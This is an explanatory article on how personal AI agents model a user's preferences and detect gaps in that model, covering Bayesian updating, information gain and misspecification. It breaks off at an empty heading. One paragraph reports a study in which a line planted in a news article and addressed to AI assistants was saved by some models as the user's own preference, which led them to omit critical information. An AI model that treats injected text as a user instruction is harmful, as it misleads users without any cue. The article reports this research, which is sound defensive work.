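# How an AI system can find and close the gaps in its model of a person

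## What does a system not know about a person, and which gaps are invisible to it?

A personal AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as answering mail, comparing prices and booking journeys. To do this without asking about every step, it has to predict what that person, the *principal*, would want. It bases these predictions on its *model of the person*, which may be a handful of numbers or several pages of notes. The model is always incomplete. Some gaps show up as uncertainty, for instance when the agent has too little evidence of how much the principal would pay for a direct flight, and the agent can then ask. Other gaps don't show up as uncertainty, so the agent makes a wrong prediction and acts on it without asking.

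These gaps became an everyday matter in 2026. Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States in September, and according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it can send email, book travel and fill out forms. OpenAI presented its competitor, Dots, three weeks later, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among its tasks. Dots have been available since December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they act proactively through whatever accounts the user opens to them, and can even make purchases. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises assistants that "learn what matters to you". If a chatbot guesses wrongly, the user can ignore its poor suggestion, but an agent that guesses wrongly may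 buy a non-refundable ticket. In one of OpenAI's examples, a refund request waits for the user's approval, but approval only helps if the user spots what is wrong with the proposal.

### Three forms of the model

The most explicit form, common in robotics, is a list of considerations, each with a numerical weight. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that ranks its possible movements by a cost function, whose adjustable parameters stand for what the person nearby might care about. The designer picks the family of functions in advance, which fixes the *hypothesis space*, the set of all preferences the robot can represent. Learning only changes the probabilities assigned to preferences in that set.

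Assistants that run on language models often keep text instead, such as a profile or a memory file with lines like "prefers aisle seats". Text can also express uncertainty. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a list of possible goals in plain language and estimates how likely each one is. In the paper's running example, a shopper starts out wanting cake ingredients, settles on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then adds that it must contain no dairy. The system can add goals to the list during the conversation, so nobody has to foresee them all.

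An ordinary line in a system's memory has no hedge attached, and it may not even come from the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), several language models summarised a local news article that contained one visible line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's own preference in every episode. Preferences stored this way then caused answers to omit critical information, and the user got no cue that anything was missing. Even a note that only described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, without requesting anything, raised the share of incomplete answers by 7 to 12 percentage points in three models, though in that case the models often flagged the omission.

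The remaining form gives a language model personal data (messages, purchases, survey answers) and has it predict what this person would choose. Researchers call this a *digital twin* when the data on one real person are extensive. Because this form has no list of considerations, none is excluded beforehand, but there is also nothing to inspect to see whether a prediction takes a particular one into account. Where the personal data run out, the model can still predict from what people in general tend to want. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about home assistants, therefore calls for such systems to disclose what their predictions are based on. A bare "72% confident" may rest on the principal's last three workdays, or "mostly on patterns from other users".

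### How a system learns from choices

An assistant that books train journeys for a woman called Ana might model only two things she cares about, price and travel time. She also avoids arriving late at night, but the model has no way to represent that.

To keep the arithmetic small, let the assistant have a single unknown, the value *v* that Ana puts on an hour of her time, in euros. It scores each journey as

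score = −price − *v* × hours

and allows for only two possibilities, *v* = 10 and *v* = 30. Before any evidence comes in, it gives each a probability of one half. This starting distribution is the *prior*.

Now Ana chooses between a slow train (€60, five hours) and a fast one (€80, four hours). If an hour is worth €10 to her, the slow train scores −110 and the fast one −120. If an hour is worth €30, the scores are −210 and −200, and the fast train is ahead by ten. People are not perfectly consistent, however, so the assistant needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry rule*, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952. Better options win more often, and the more so the bigger the difference:

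P(Ana picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

β is how consistent the assistant assumes Ana to be. At β = 0, she chooses at random. At β = 0.1, an option that leads by ten points has a 73% chance of being picked, and at a very large β she almost always picks the higher-scoring option. Bobu and colleagues apply the same idea to a continuous range of movements, and their formula reduces to this one when there are only two options.

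Suppose Ana takes the fast train. That choice had a probability of 73% if *v* = 30 and of 27% if *v* = 10. These two figures are the *likelihood*: how probable the observed choice would be under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the prior and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(*v* | choice) = P(choice | *v*) × P(*v*) / (sum of the same product over all values of *v*)

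The result is the *posterior*, which is now 73% for *v* = 30 and serves as the prior for the next choice. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 88%, and after five it reaches 99.3%.

This would look like successful learning even if Ana cared mostly about when she arrives. Suppose both trains left at 17:30, and the slow one arrived at 22:30 and the fast one at 21:30. Suppose also that an hour is worth only €10 to Ana, but arriving after 22:00 is as bad for her as losing €40. She would then take the fast train about 95% of the time because it arrives before 22:00. The assistant's model has no term for arrival time, so the assistant attributes her choices to travel time. Ana then has to choose between an express (€75, three hours, arriving at 23:30) and an afternoon train (€70, four hours, arriving at 18:00). The assistant predicts a 92% probability that she wants the express, when the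 true probability is 3%.

More choices of the same kind would not have helped, because Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses it starts with and cannot add new ones. Ana's case is called *misspecification*, meaning that the real preferences lie outside the hypothesis space. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because cups should travel close to the table, while the robot's model does not include distance to the table. They point out that even methods that carefully track uncertainty work out which hypothesis might be correct without checking whether any of them is.

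### Four kinds of gap

The vocabulary for such errors comes from work on classifiers. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call an error a *known unknown* when the model has low confidence in its answer, and an *unknown unknown* when the model is highly confident. They give the example of an image classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may come to rely on colour alone and then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. A *blind spot* is a class of situations in which a system is confidently wrong for one underlying reason. For Ana's assistant, fast trains that arrive late are a blind spot.

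Lakkaraju and colleagues sort individual predictions. When a system models a person, it is also useful to identify which part of the model is at fault, because different faults need different remedies. Ana's assistant can have four kinds of gap.

**An uncertain weight.** After Ana's first choice, the assistant assigns a 73% probability to one value of her time and 27% to the other. This is a known unknown, and the system can calculate how much a given question would reduce the uncertainty on average (the *expected information gain*). *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies known unknowns in a written profile. Its agent has a complete catalogue of attributes a user might have preferences about, and it chooses questions from the fields that are still empty, without ever guessing a value. Every gap is named before the search begins, which makes the task much easier than a real assistant's.

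**A system can be confident in a wrong weight.** Suppose the assistant got to know Ana when she was a student. She took the cheap, slow train in broad daylight five times, and the assistant's model put a 99.3% probability on her valuing an hour at €10. She has since found a well-paid job and would now pay €30. The model includes the right consideration but has the wrong number for it, and five choices in the other direction would bring the odds back to even. But Ana may never make those choices. If the assistant books the cheap train by itself and she puts up with it, it learns nothing. Something similar happens within a single conversation. Ma and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that language-model agents often make confident assumptions about a user's intent early on and then fail to recover from them.

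The late arrival is a **missing consideration**. The assistant reads the arrival time in the timetable at every booking, but arrival time is not part of its model. If the catalogue in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* had included a field for the latest acceptable arrival, the field would have been empty, and the assistant could have asked about it. In other cases the relevant fact, such as an unlit path between the station and Ana's flat, is not in the assistant's data at all.

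A person can also seem fickle when the system's model lacks a factor that affects their choices. An and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to too little data from variability inherent to the person, and they recommend that an assistant stop asking once further questions no longer reduce the ambiguity. This is sound advice for someone who doesn't mind either way, but An and colleagues acknowledge that a person's choices may also depend on factors unavailable to the assistant. For example, Ana pays extra for speed in the evening and refuses to in the morning. Her choices look erratic if the model doesn't include arrival times, and an assistant that attributed them to her temperament would stop asking while there was still a missing factor to find.

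**A system can learn a correct rule but miss an exception to it.** Suppose Ana does not want to arrive after ten, but does not mind a late train when her sister meets her at the station. The model needs a condition that switches the rule off when her sister is there. A separate weight for her sister's presence would not capture this, because her presence makes no difference to an afternoon arrival. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds such conditions to travel requests. For example, a traveller who asks for restaurants rated 3.8 or better might accept 3.3 where a meal costs less than $30 on average. In simulated trips, a planner that followed the original request delivered an acceptable plan in 12% of cases. With one such trade-off added, the same planner did so in 55%. The researchers constructed every case to include a worthwhile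 trade-off, so the figures indicate how much an overlooked exception can matter, but not how common exceptions are.

The only gap the system normally detects is the uncertain weight. Exceptions are particularly easy to miss because the rule usually holds. If Ana's sister comes to the station twice a year, the assistant will be right about late trains nearly all the time.

### Gaps that the person shares

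In the example so far, Ana knows what she wants and would have told the assistant if it had asked about late arrivals. It is just as possible that she has never put this preference into words. She has always picked the train that got in earlier, but if someone asks her why, she says that she likes fast trains. Her account of herself then has the same gap as the model, and if the assistant asks the open question "What matters to you when you travel?", she will mention price and speed but not arrival time.

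*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, separates these two situations with *simulated users*, language models that play a customer with a hidden list of preferences. Some preferences are held but unsaid, such as a shoe size, and the simulated user reveals them when the agent asks. Others are "triggered". For example, a customer who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes realises they want one only when the agent mentions a shoe that has it. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, scored 0.80 out of 1 for satisfying unsaid shopping preferences and 0.23 for triggered ones. In travel, it scored 0.88 and 0.65. The simulated users had instructions to deflect general questions about triggered preferences, so asking was expected to fail. The low shopping score instead reflects how seldom the agents brought up the relevant feature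 unprompted. The travel score is harder to interpret because a booking could satisfy a triggered preference by luck.

Evidence from people is more limited. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 participants to judge six travel scenarios each on behalf of a described traveller. In every scenario where a plan outside the traveller's request offered a trade-off that suited the traveller, a majority chose that plan. When the plan compensated with something the traveller did not care about, most kept to the request. People evidently do not treat a request as the limit of what is acceptable. But the participants were given the traveller's preferences, so the study cannot show how well people know their own.

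If Ana could state the preference, the assistant only needs to ask a well-aimed question. Otherwise, it has to show her something concrete, such as the 23:30 express, and watch how she reacts. In the simulated trips of Zhang and colleagues, agents that showed plans scored 9.7 points higher out of 100 on matching the acceptable plans than agents that asked about preferences, when both were allowed ten answers.

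There may also be less to discover than this suggests. Ma and colleagues follow a line of cognitive science on which people construct preferences while making a decision, rather than retrieving ones they already have. On that view, seeing the express at 23:30 helps Ana form her dislike of late arrivals as well as revealing it. When Ana says nothing about late trains, the assistant can't easily tell whether she forgot to mention them, has never noticed that she avoids them, or hasn't yet made up her mind.

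## How does a system choose its questions, and which gaps does that method overlook?

An assistant can't ask Ana about everything, so it needs a way to rank the possible questions. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced it in 1956. The system asks the highest-scoring question, updates its model with the answer and scores all the questions again, a procedure known as *Bayesian experimental design*. This procedure handles known unknowns well but missing considerations badly, because the scores come from the same model that lacks them.

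### What a question is worth

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If one of two possible answers has probability *p*, the entropy is

H = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂ (1 − *p*)

This comes to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one of them has a probability of 90%, and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question is

I(*w*; *y*) = H(*y*) − E[H(*y* | *w*)]

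Here *w* is what the system is trying to learn, such as the value of Ana's time, and *y* is her answer. H(*y*) is the system's current uncertainty about the answer. H(*y* | *w*) is the uncertainty that would remain if *w* were known, and E averages this over the possible values of *w*, weighted by their current probabilities. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing Ana well enough. The subtracted term is noise, since even someone who knew her perfectly couldn't predict every choice.

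Ana's assistant again allows for two hypotheses, at even odds: an hour is worth €30 to her, so that time matters more than price, or it is worth €10, and price matters more. The assistant could ask whether she would pay €44 extra for a fast train that saves two hours and twelve minutes. With β = 0.1, as before, she would take the fast train with a probability of 0.9 if an hour is worth €30 and 0.1 if it is worth €10. Then

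H(*y*) = 1 bit, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

H(*y* | *w*) = 0.47 bits under either hypothesis

I(*w*; *y*) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Measuring how much Ana's answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty about the value of an hour gives the same result. Before the question, that uncertainty is 1 bit. Whatever Ana answers, one hypothesis ends up at 90% and the other at 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

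The score drops as the assistant learns. If Ana takes the fast train, a second question of the same kind scores only 0.21 bits, and after two such answers a third scores 0.03. The assistant then moves on to other topics without being told to.

The subtraction also filters out questions whose answers are merely hard to predict. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of 20 Questions in which one player has to guess which person the other has in mind. The candidates include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Hugh Laurie. In the paper's illustrative figures, "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is nearly as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but it is worth only 0.01 bits because knowing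 that the person is Elvis, for example, would hardly help to answer it.

### A question worth exactly nothing

Suppose the assistant could also ask Ana to choose between two trains that cost the same and take equally long, one arriving at 18:00 and the other at 23:00. Its model scores a journey only by price and travel time, so the two trains get the same score whether an hour is worth €10 or €30, and the model predicts a 50/50 choice under both hypotheses. H(*y*) and H(*y* | *w*) are both 1 bit, so the expected information gain is zero.

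Yet this question would expose the gap. The real Ana, for whom arriving after 22:00 is as bad as losing €40, would choose the earlier train about 98% of the time. A few such choices in a row would be unlikely under a model that gives each a 50% chance. But the assistant has no reason to ask, since every question with a positive score comes first. The score stays at zero as the interview goes on, because Ana's other answers only shift probability between €10 and €30, and the prediction is 50/50 for both.

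Choudhury and colleagues give an example where a score of zero is right. In an interview about someone's taste in films, their favourite ice cream is very uncertain, but knowing it wouldn't help predict their taste in films. Ana's arrival time also scores zero. In both cases the predicted answer doesn't depend on anything in the model, so the score is the same whether a topic is irrelevant or the designer forgot it.

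A cruder rule, which picks the question with the most uncertain answer using H(*y*) alone, would do better here. The arrival question then scores a full bit, which ties it with the fast-train question at first and puts it well ahead after one answer, when the train question's entropy has dropped to 0.68. But the same rule would also select the question about ice cream. When Choudhury and colleagues tried it on simulated film viewers, it did no better than letting a language model make up its own questions. The subtraction makes an interview efficient as long as the model contains everything that matters, but when something is missing, it also discards the questions that could reveal the gap.

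### How a missing consideration creates false confidence

One might expect a model with a missing consideration to at least stay unsure of itself. Often it becomes more certain instead. Suppose that all the cheap trains on Ana's route arrive after 22:00. Three times the assistant offers her the choice between a cheap train and a fast one, and three times she refuses the cheap one. Each refusal is nine times as probable if an hour is worth €30 as if it is worth €10 (0.9 against 0.1). Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds by nine each time:

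9 × 9 × 9 = 729

The assistant started from even odds and now wrongly puts the odds at 729 to 1 that Ana values time over price. An hour is worth only €10 to her, and she refused the cheap trains because they arrived late. Given her real preferences, she refuses a cheap late train 86% of the time, so three refusals in a row are the most likely outcome rather than bad luck for the assistant.

The same false confidence keeps the assistant from correcting the mistake. If it offered Ana a midday choice between two trains that both arrived in the afternoon, she would take the cheaper one nine times out of ten. But because the assistant is already 99.9% sure, it expects to gain only 0.0035 bits from asking that question. Its entropy about the value of an hour has fallen from 1 bit to 0.015, so its own measure rates the interview a great success despite the mistake.

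In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon. They used a known scoring rule to compare pairs of movements, and a model learned from these comparisons how to score feeding. The robot then trained to maximize the model's score. It succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the model's inputs included everything the rule depended on, but in only 4.0% when they omitted information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

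The robot could have done the job without observing the food. A robot that also could not observe it, but was given the true scoring rule, succeeded 99.0% of the time. The learning failed because the comparisons still depended on the food, and the model attributed the differences to things it could observe. It gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight to the angle of a joint and to parts of the arm's motion that had no bearing on the true rule.

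A system can also misjudge a consideration that is in the data if it always occurs together with something else. In another of these experiments, the model had all the information it needed and 52,326 comparisons to learn from. But the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the examples, and the model learned that a spoon further back is better, without limit. The robot then moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head, and its success rate was 60.3%. The model had predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but this didn't reveal the error because those comparisons were of the same kind as the ones it had learned from.

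### Beliefs settle on the best wrong hypothesis

Whether more answers help Ana's assistant depends on what it asks about. Each time she refuses a cheap late train, the odds in favour of €30 rise by a factor of nine. Each time she takes the cheap train in the daytime, they fall by the same factor. Whether the odds rise or fall overall therefore depends on the mix of evening and daytime questions.

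The general result concerns the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a hypothesis's predictions are from the true probabilities:

D = sum over all answers of P_true(answer) × log₂ (P_true(answer) / P_hypothesis(answer))

D is zero if the hypothesis predicts the true probabilities and grows as the predictions get worse. A 1966 paper by R. H. Berk examines where Bayesian beliefs end up when the model is incorrect, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the analysis to models with infinitely many dimensions. When the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence D from it, so the system becomes confident in hypotheses that are wrong, though closer to the truth than the alternatives it considered.

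For Ana, the divergences in bits are as follows, with the last column averaging over a series in which three out of four questions concern evening trains:

| Hypothesis | Evening question | Daytime question | Average, three evening to one daytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour is worth €30 | 0.01 | 2.54 | 0.64 |
| An hour is worth €10 | 2.28 | 0 | 1.71 |

The hypothesis of €30 has the smaller average, so its probability approaches 100% as the answers accumulate, although it is badly wrong about every daytime journey. If fewer than about 53% of the questions concerned evening trains, the assistant would become equally sure of €10. That is the correct value of an hour, but the assistant would still be wrong about every late train. To find out that neither hypothesis fits, the assistant has to separately compare its predictions with what Ana does.

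### When the faulty model also picks the questions

In active learning, the system determines the mix of questions, which is why the mix matters so much. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that misspecification is a problem for any Bayesian method but can be particularly serious in experimental design, which uses the model to gather the data as well as to interpret them. Ana's assistant gives evening and daytime versions of the fast-train question the same score because arrival time is not in its model, so it has no reason to balance them. If the timetable has mostly evening trains, most of the questions will be about evening trains.

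Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, used simulations to test whether choosing questions by information gain can do worse than choosing them at random. In the simplest test, the true relationship was a curve and the model could only fit straight lines. Measurements near the two ends of the range are the most informative about a straight line, but a line drawn through the ends of a curve can be far off in the middle. Random measurements led to better predictions in this test. When the model could represent the curve, both methods reached the same accuracy, but choosing by information gain reached it sooner.

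They then applied the same comparison to preferences. A simulated person accepted or declined gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learning system assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. In the critical test, the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better. In this theory, among other things, people weigh probabilities unevenly. The researchers set its parameters so that no version of the classical theory could match it. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each, the system that chose its questions by information gain predicted responses to the full set of 200 gambles less accurately than the system that asked at random. Larger mismatches between model and truth generally came with larger losses in accuracy, though less regularly than in the line-fitting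 test.

This does not make random questions a remedy. They brought the learning system closer to the best hypothesis in its space, but that hypothesis was still wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the two problems. They split a model's average squared prediction error into three parts:

error = misspecification bias + estimation bias + 2 × interaction

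The misspecification bias is the distance between the truth and the best hypothesis in the space, and more data doesn't reduce it. The estimation bias is the distance between that best hypothesis and what the system has learned so far. The interaction is positive when both errors point in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel out. Good questions can influence only the estimation bias and the interaction. Tang and colleagues list omitted variables among the common causes of misspecification, and Ana's arrival time is an omitted variable.

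### Corrections to the score

One precaution is to assume that people are less consistent than they seem. Sloman and colleagues found that the bias was weaker in models with more built-in noise, and in the line-fitting test it disappeared. In Ana's case, if the assistant assumed that she follows her preferences with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, three refusals would give odds of about 13 to 1 rather than 729 to 1. However, the assistant would also learn more slowly when its model is right, since the question about the fast train would yield 0.12 bits instead of 0.53.

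Tang and colleagues multiply the expected information gain by two factors. One favours questions that resemble the situations in which the system will later have to make predictions, and the other favours questions where the two kinds of error are likely to cancel out. In three simulated tasks (fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and timing blood samples), this corrected score led to better predictions than information gain alone. None of the tasks involved preferences, but the first factor would plausibly help Ana's assistant. If she makes most of her journeys in the daytime, it would favour questions about daytime journeys. The question about two trains that differ only in arrival time would still score zero, however, because its information gain is zero and the factors only multiply that gain.

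Other methods allow for errors in the model that nobody has specified. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes both how the system chooses questions and how it updates on the answers, so that an inaccurate model is less likely to distort either. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) scores each question by the information it would yield in the worst case. This requires a limit on how far the truth may deviate from the model. Without one, the worst case is a person whose answers have nothing to do with the unknown quantity, so every question scores zero and the method cannot choose between them.

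*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) comes closest to what Ana's assistant needs. One of its scores rewards experiments whose results would distinguish between competing models, and so would detect that a model fails. But this score only works if there is a competing model, so a person or another program must first have suggested that arrival time might matter.

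Even a weak suggestion would be enough to make the assistant ask about arrival times. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to the idea that arriving after 22:00 is as bad for Ana as losing €40, and otherwise keeps its old model. The question about two trains that differ only in arrival time is then worth 0.042 bits instead of zero. The question about the fast train is worth much more at first, 0.53 bits, but its value drops to 0.03 bits after two matching answers, and the assistant would then ask about arrival times. Giving the idea a small probability instead of none therefore matters more than any later refinement of the score.

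### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Language models can supply such suggestions because their training data contain a lot about what people care about. They are less reliable at deciding what to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29% of attempts by leading models to ask about preferences made the final response fit the user worse than a generic one. Several groups therefore use the language model to propose what might matter and an explicit calculation to select the questions.

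*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OPEN, a system for recommending news articles. GPT-4 named ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. A Bayesian model gave each feature a weight and searched for the most informative comparison between two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features. GPT-4 then put the comparison into words and made up two sample articles to go with it. After each choice the reader made, the Bayesian model updated its weights by the Bradley-Terry rule.

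Unlike most work in this area, OPEN was tested with real people. About 40 participants per condition answered questions for five minutes, then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The test measured how much, and how early, the questions improved predictions of these choices. OPEN did better than GPT-4 alone, both at choosing comparisons and at using the answers. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did. One participant who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions said the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

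Handa and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the same ten features throughout the conversation is a limitation. The system is also slower to learn that a feature matters if GPT-4 ranked it low, because the model starts with a stronger assumption that the feature's weight is close to zero. As a next step, they suggest that the system could look for new features when its uncertainty increases. That would catch some gaps, but not the one in Ana's assistant, because the missing consideration made the assistant's uncertainty fall.

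BED-LLM, the system of Choudhury and colleagues, does not use a fixed list. At each turn, a language model writes a varied set of complete hypotheses, for example whole paragraphs describing a person's taste in films. The system discards those that contradict earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability. The language model then proposes questions and estimates how a person matching each hypothesis would answer. The system uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest.

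In 20 Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with just telling the language model to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 45% to 93% for animals and from 45% to 86% for celebrities. All six language models tested date from 2024, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the absolute success rates. Without the step that discards contradicted hypotheses, GPT-4o guessed only 25% of the animals, because it kept considering candidates that earlier answers had ruled out.

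Preferences were harder. The researchers gave 200 written taste profiles to a language model that played the viewers. After up to five multiple-choice questions, the system recommended ten films, and the model playing the viewer rated how well they matched the profile. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of the simpler methods, but direct prompting came closer to it than in the guessing game. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when different kinds of language model asked and answered the questions. Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates misspecification. The result does show that the method tolerates answers whose probabilities differ from the ones it expected. It is little evidence of how the method handles a consideration missing from its model, since in the guessing game the player can eventually come up with the right animal.

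An open set of hypotheses still has an advantage. If Ana mentions that she hates arriving at night, the next batch of profiles can include this even if no designer foresaw it. If she doesn't mention it, a sampled profile has to include it by chance. When none does, and the language model predicts the same answer to the arrival question for every profile, that question scores zero, as it did for the two-hypothesis assistant. This is a practical concern because Choudhury and colleagues found that language models by default concentrate heavily on a few hypotheses, even when the prompt asks for a wide range. BED-LLM counters this by requesting varied batches and then ignoring the language model's estimates of how likely each hypothesis is.

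### What adaptive questions add

Bose and colleagues returned to a fixed list of criteria but added knowledge of how preferences correlate. Their system, CAPE, personalises answers to medical, mathematical and everyday questions for users it knows nothing about yet. It considers 15 criteria per task, such as a conversational tone, formal definitions or real-world examples, and learns how they correlate from the complete profiles of other users. If a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate that they want formal definitions and asks about those next. At the end, it also predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

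The tests covered four sets of 100 problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem, and CAPE could ask each user five questions. Users cared about only two to four criteria on average, so a question picked at random would usually be about something the user didn't care about. On a scale where a generic response scores 0% and a response written with full knowledge of the user's profile scores 100%, CAPE averaged 80.8%. A language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error reached 68.5%. That model has eight billion parameters, while CAPE's preference model has about 12,000. On one of the four sets, the larger model had learned to ask every user the same sequence of questions.

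A system that asked no questions and assumed each user had average preferences scored 75.5%, averaged over the four sets. Five well-chosen questions therefore improved on population data alone by about five points.

The choice of questions accounted for only a small part of even this gain. When CAPE chose its questions adaptively, five of them closed 24% of the remaining gap. In random order, five questions closed 21% and six matched the adaptive result, so adaptive selection needed about one fewer question per user. Without the learned connections between preferences, the results stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. Most of the benefit came from what each answer implied about the other criteria.

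The same connections can lead CAPE to misjudge unusual people. If someone goes against the pattern by wanting both formal definitions and a chatty tone, CAPE may be too confident in its guess about the preference it didn't ask about. The experiment was also unlikely to reveal criteria missing from the list, because every question concerned a listed criterion and the simulated users answered only what they were asked. Bose and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of new criteria to future work and say the system doesn't help users form preferences they have not yet considered.

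### A catalogue in which every gap has a name

Information gain counts every bit about a person equally, whether or not it will ever affect a decision. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, the study of a web agent with a complete catalogue of user attributes, uses a more practical measure. For each missing attribute, the agent estimates how much knowing the value would improve its performance on future tasks, then subtracts a penalty for asking. Suppose that knowing Ana's preferred seat improves each booking by 0.05 points and the penalty for asking is 0.15. The question isn't worthwhile for a single booking, but over four bookings the improvement totals 0.20, which exceeds the penalty.

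Looking ahead to future tasks changes which gaps the agent closes. In a simulation with 16 kinds of task and a horizon of 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. An agent that considered only the current task acquired 5.1% of these, compared with 80.3% for the agent that looked ahead.

Those improvements are large, but they all concern known unknowns, where the agent knows the attribute and lacks only its value. A language model selects promising fields from the catalogue, and the program checks that each one is actually there. The program judges an attribute's relevance to a kind of task by counting the sample tasks whose scoring rules refer to it. If neither the catalogue nor the scoring rules mention late arrivals, the agent cannot propose a question about them, no matter how many more journeys Ana makes.

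## What in a person's behaviour shows that the model is incomplete?

Ana's assistant can't find its missing consideration by calculating information gain, because the calculation relies on the model that lacks it. But her choices depend on everything she cares about, so they may not fit the model. Two methods from robotics look for signs of a missing consideration in people's behaviour. One checks whether any available hypothesis explains the behaviour, and the other measures which aspects of it stay constant and which vary.

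### When no hypothesis fits

So far the assistant has assumed that Ana is consistent to a fixed degree, β = 0.1. Suppose it now estimates β as well, allowing for either 0.1 or 0. If β is 0, her choices have nothing to do with the assistant's scores. The two values of β and the two possible values of an hour make four combinations, each with a starting probability of 25%.

The assistant asks Ana six times whether she wants the fast train, which costs €44 more and takes two hours and twelve minutes less. Four of the journeys are in the evening, when the cheap train arrives after 22:00, and two are during the day. Ana takes the fast train for all four evening journeys and the cheap train for both daytime ones.

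| Hypothesis | Probability of these six choices |
|---|---|
| An hour is worth €30, β = 0.1 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0066 |
| An hour is worth €10, β = 0.1 | 0.1⁴ × 0.9² = 0.0001 |
| Either value, β = 0 | 0.5⁶ = 0.0156 |

With β fixed at 0.1, the assistant would compare only the first two rows and put the odds at 81 to 1 in favour of €30. When it also estimates β, it assigns 82% to β = 0, and the probability of €30 is only 59%. The assistant has learned little about the value of Ana's time, but it has found that its model explains her choices worse than a coin toss would.

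Bobu and colleagues developed this idea for robot arms in 2020, building on earlier work that predicted the paths of pedestrians. They call β the robot's *situational confidence*. If θ stands for the weights in the robot's cost function, the probability of a movement is

P(movement | θ, β) = e^(−β × cost of the movement under θ) / (sum of the same expression over all possible movements)

Bayes' rule then updates θ and β together. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot concludes that none of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour. The robot has to keep the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions.

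Without an estimate of β, a robot compares its hypotheses only with one another, so it can become confident in one that fits the person's behaviour poorly but better than the others do. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated arm that a person steers with the robot's help. In one case, the arm moved towards a goal that was missing from the robot's list. Because one of the two listed goals lay closer to the arm's path, the robot's belief in that goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that helped in proportion to this belief would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. Situational confidence, the paper's estimate of β, stayed low for both listed goals, so a robot that relied on it would have left the person in control.

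*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation of financial decisions in which a slightly wrong account of someone's attitude to risk also reached a probability of 1. An AI system can't tell from the probability alone whether the most probable account is nearly right or far off.

### Experiments with a robot arm

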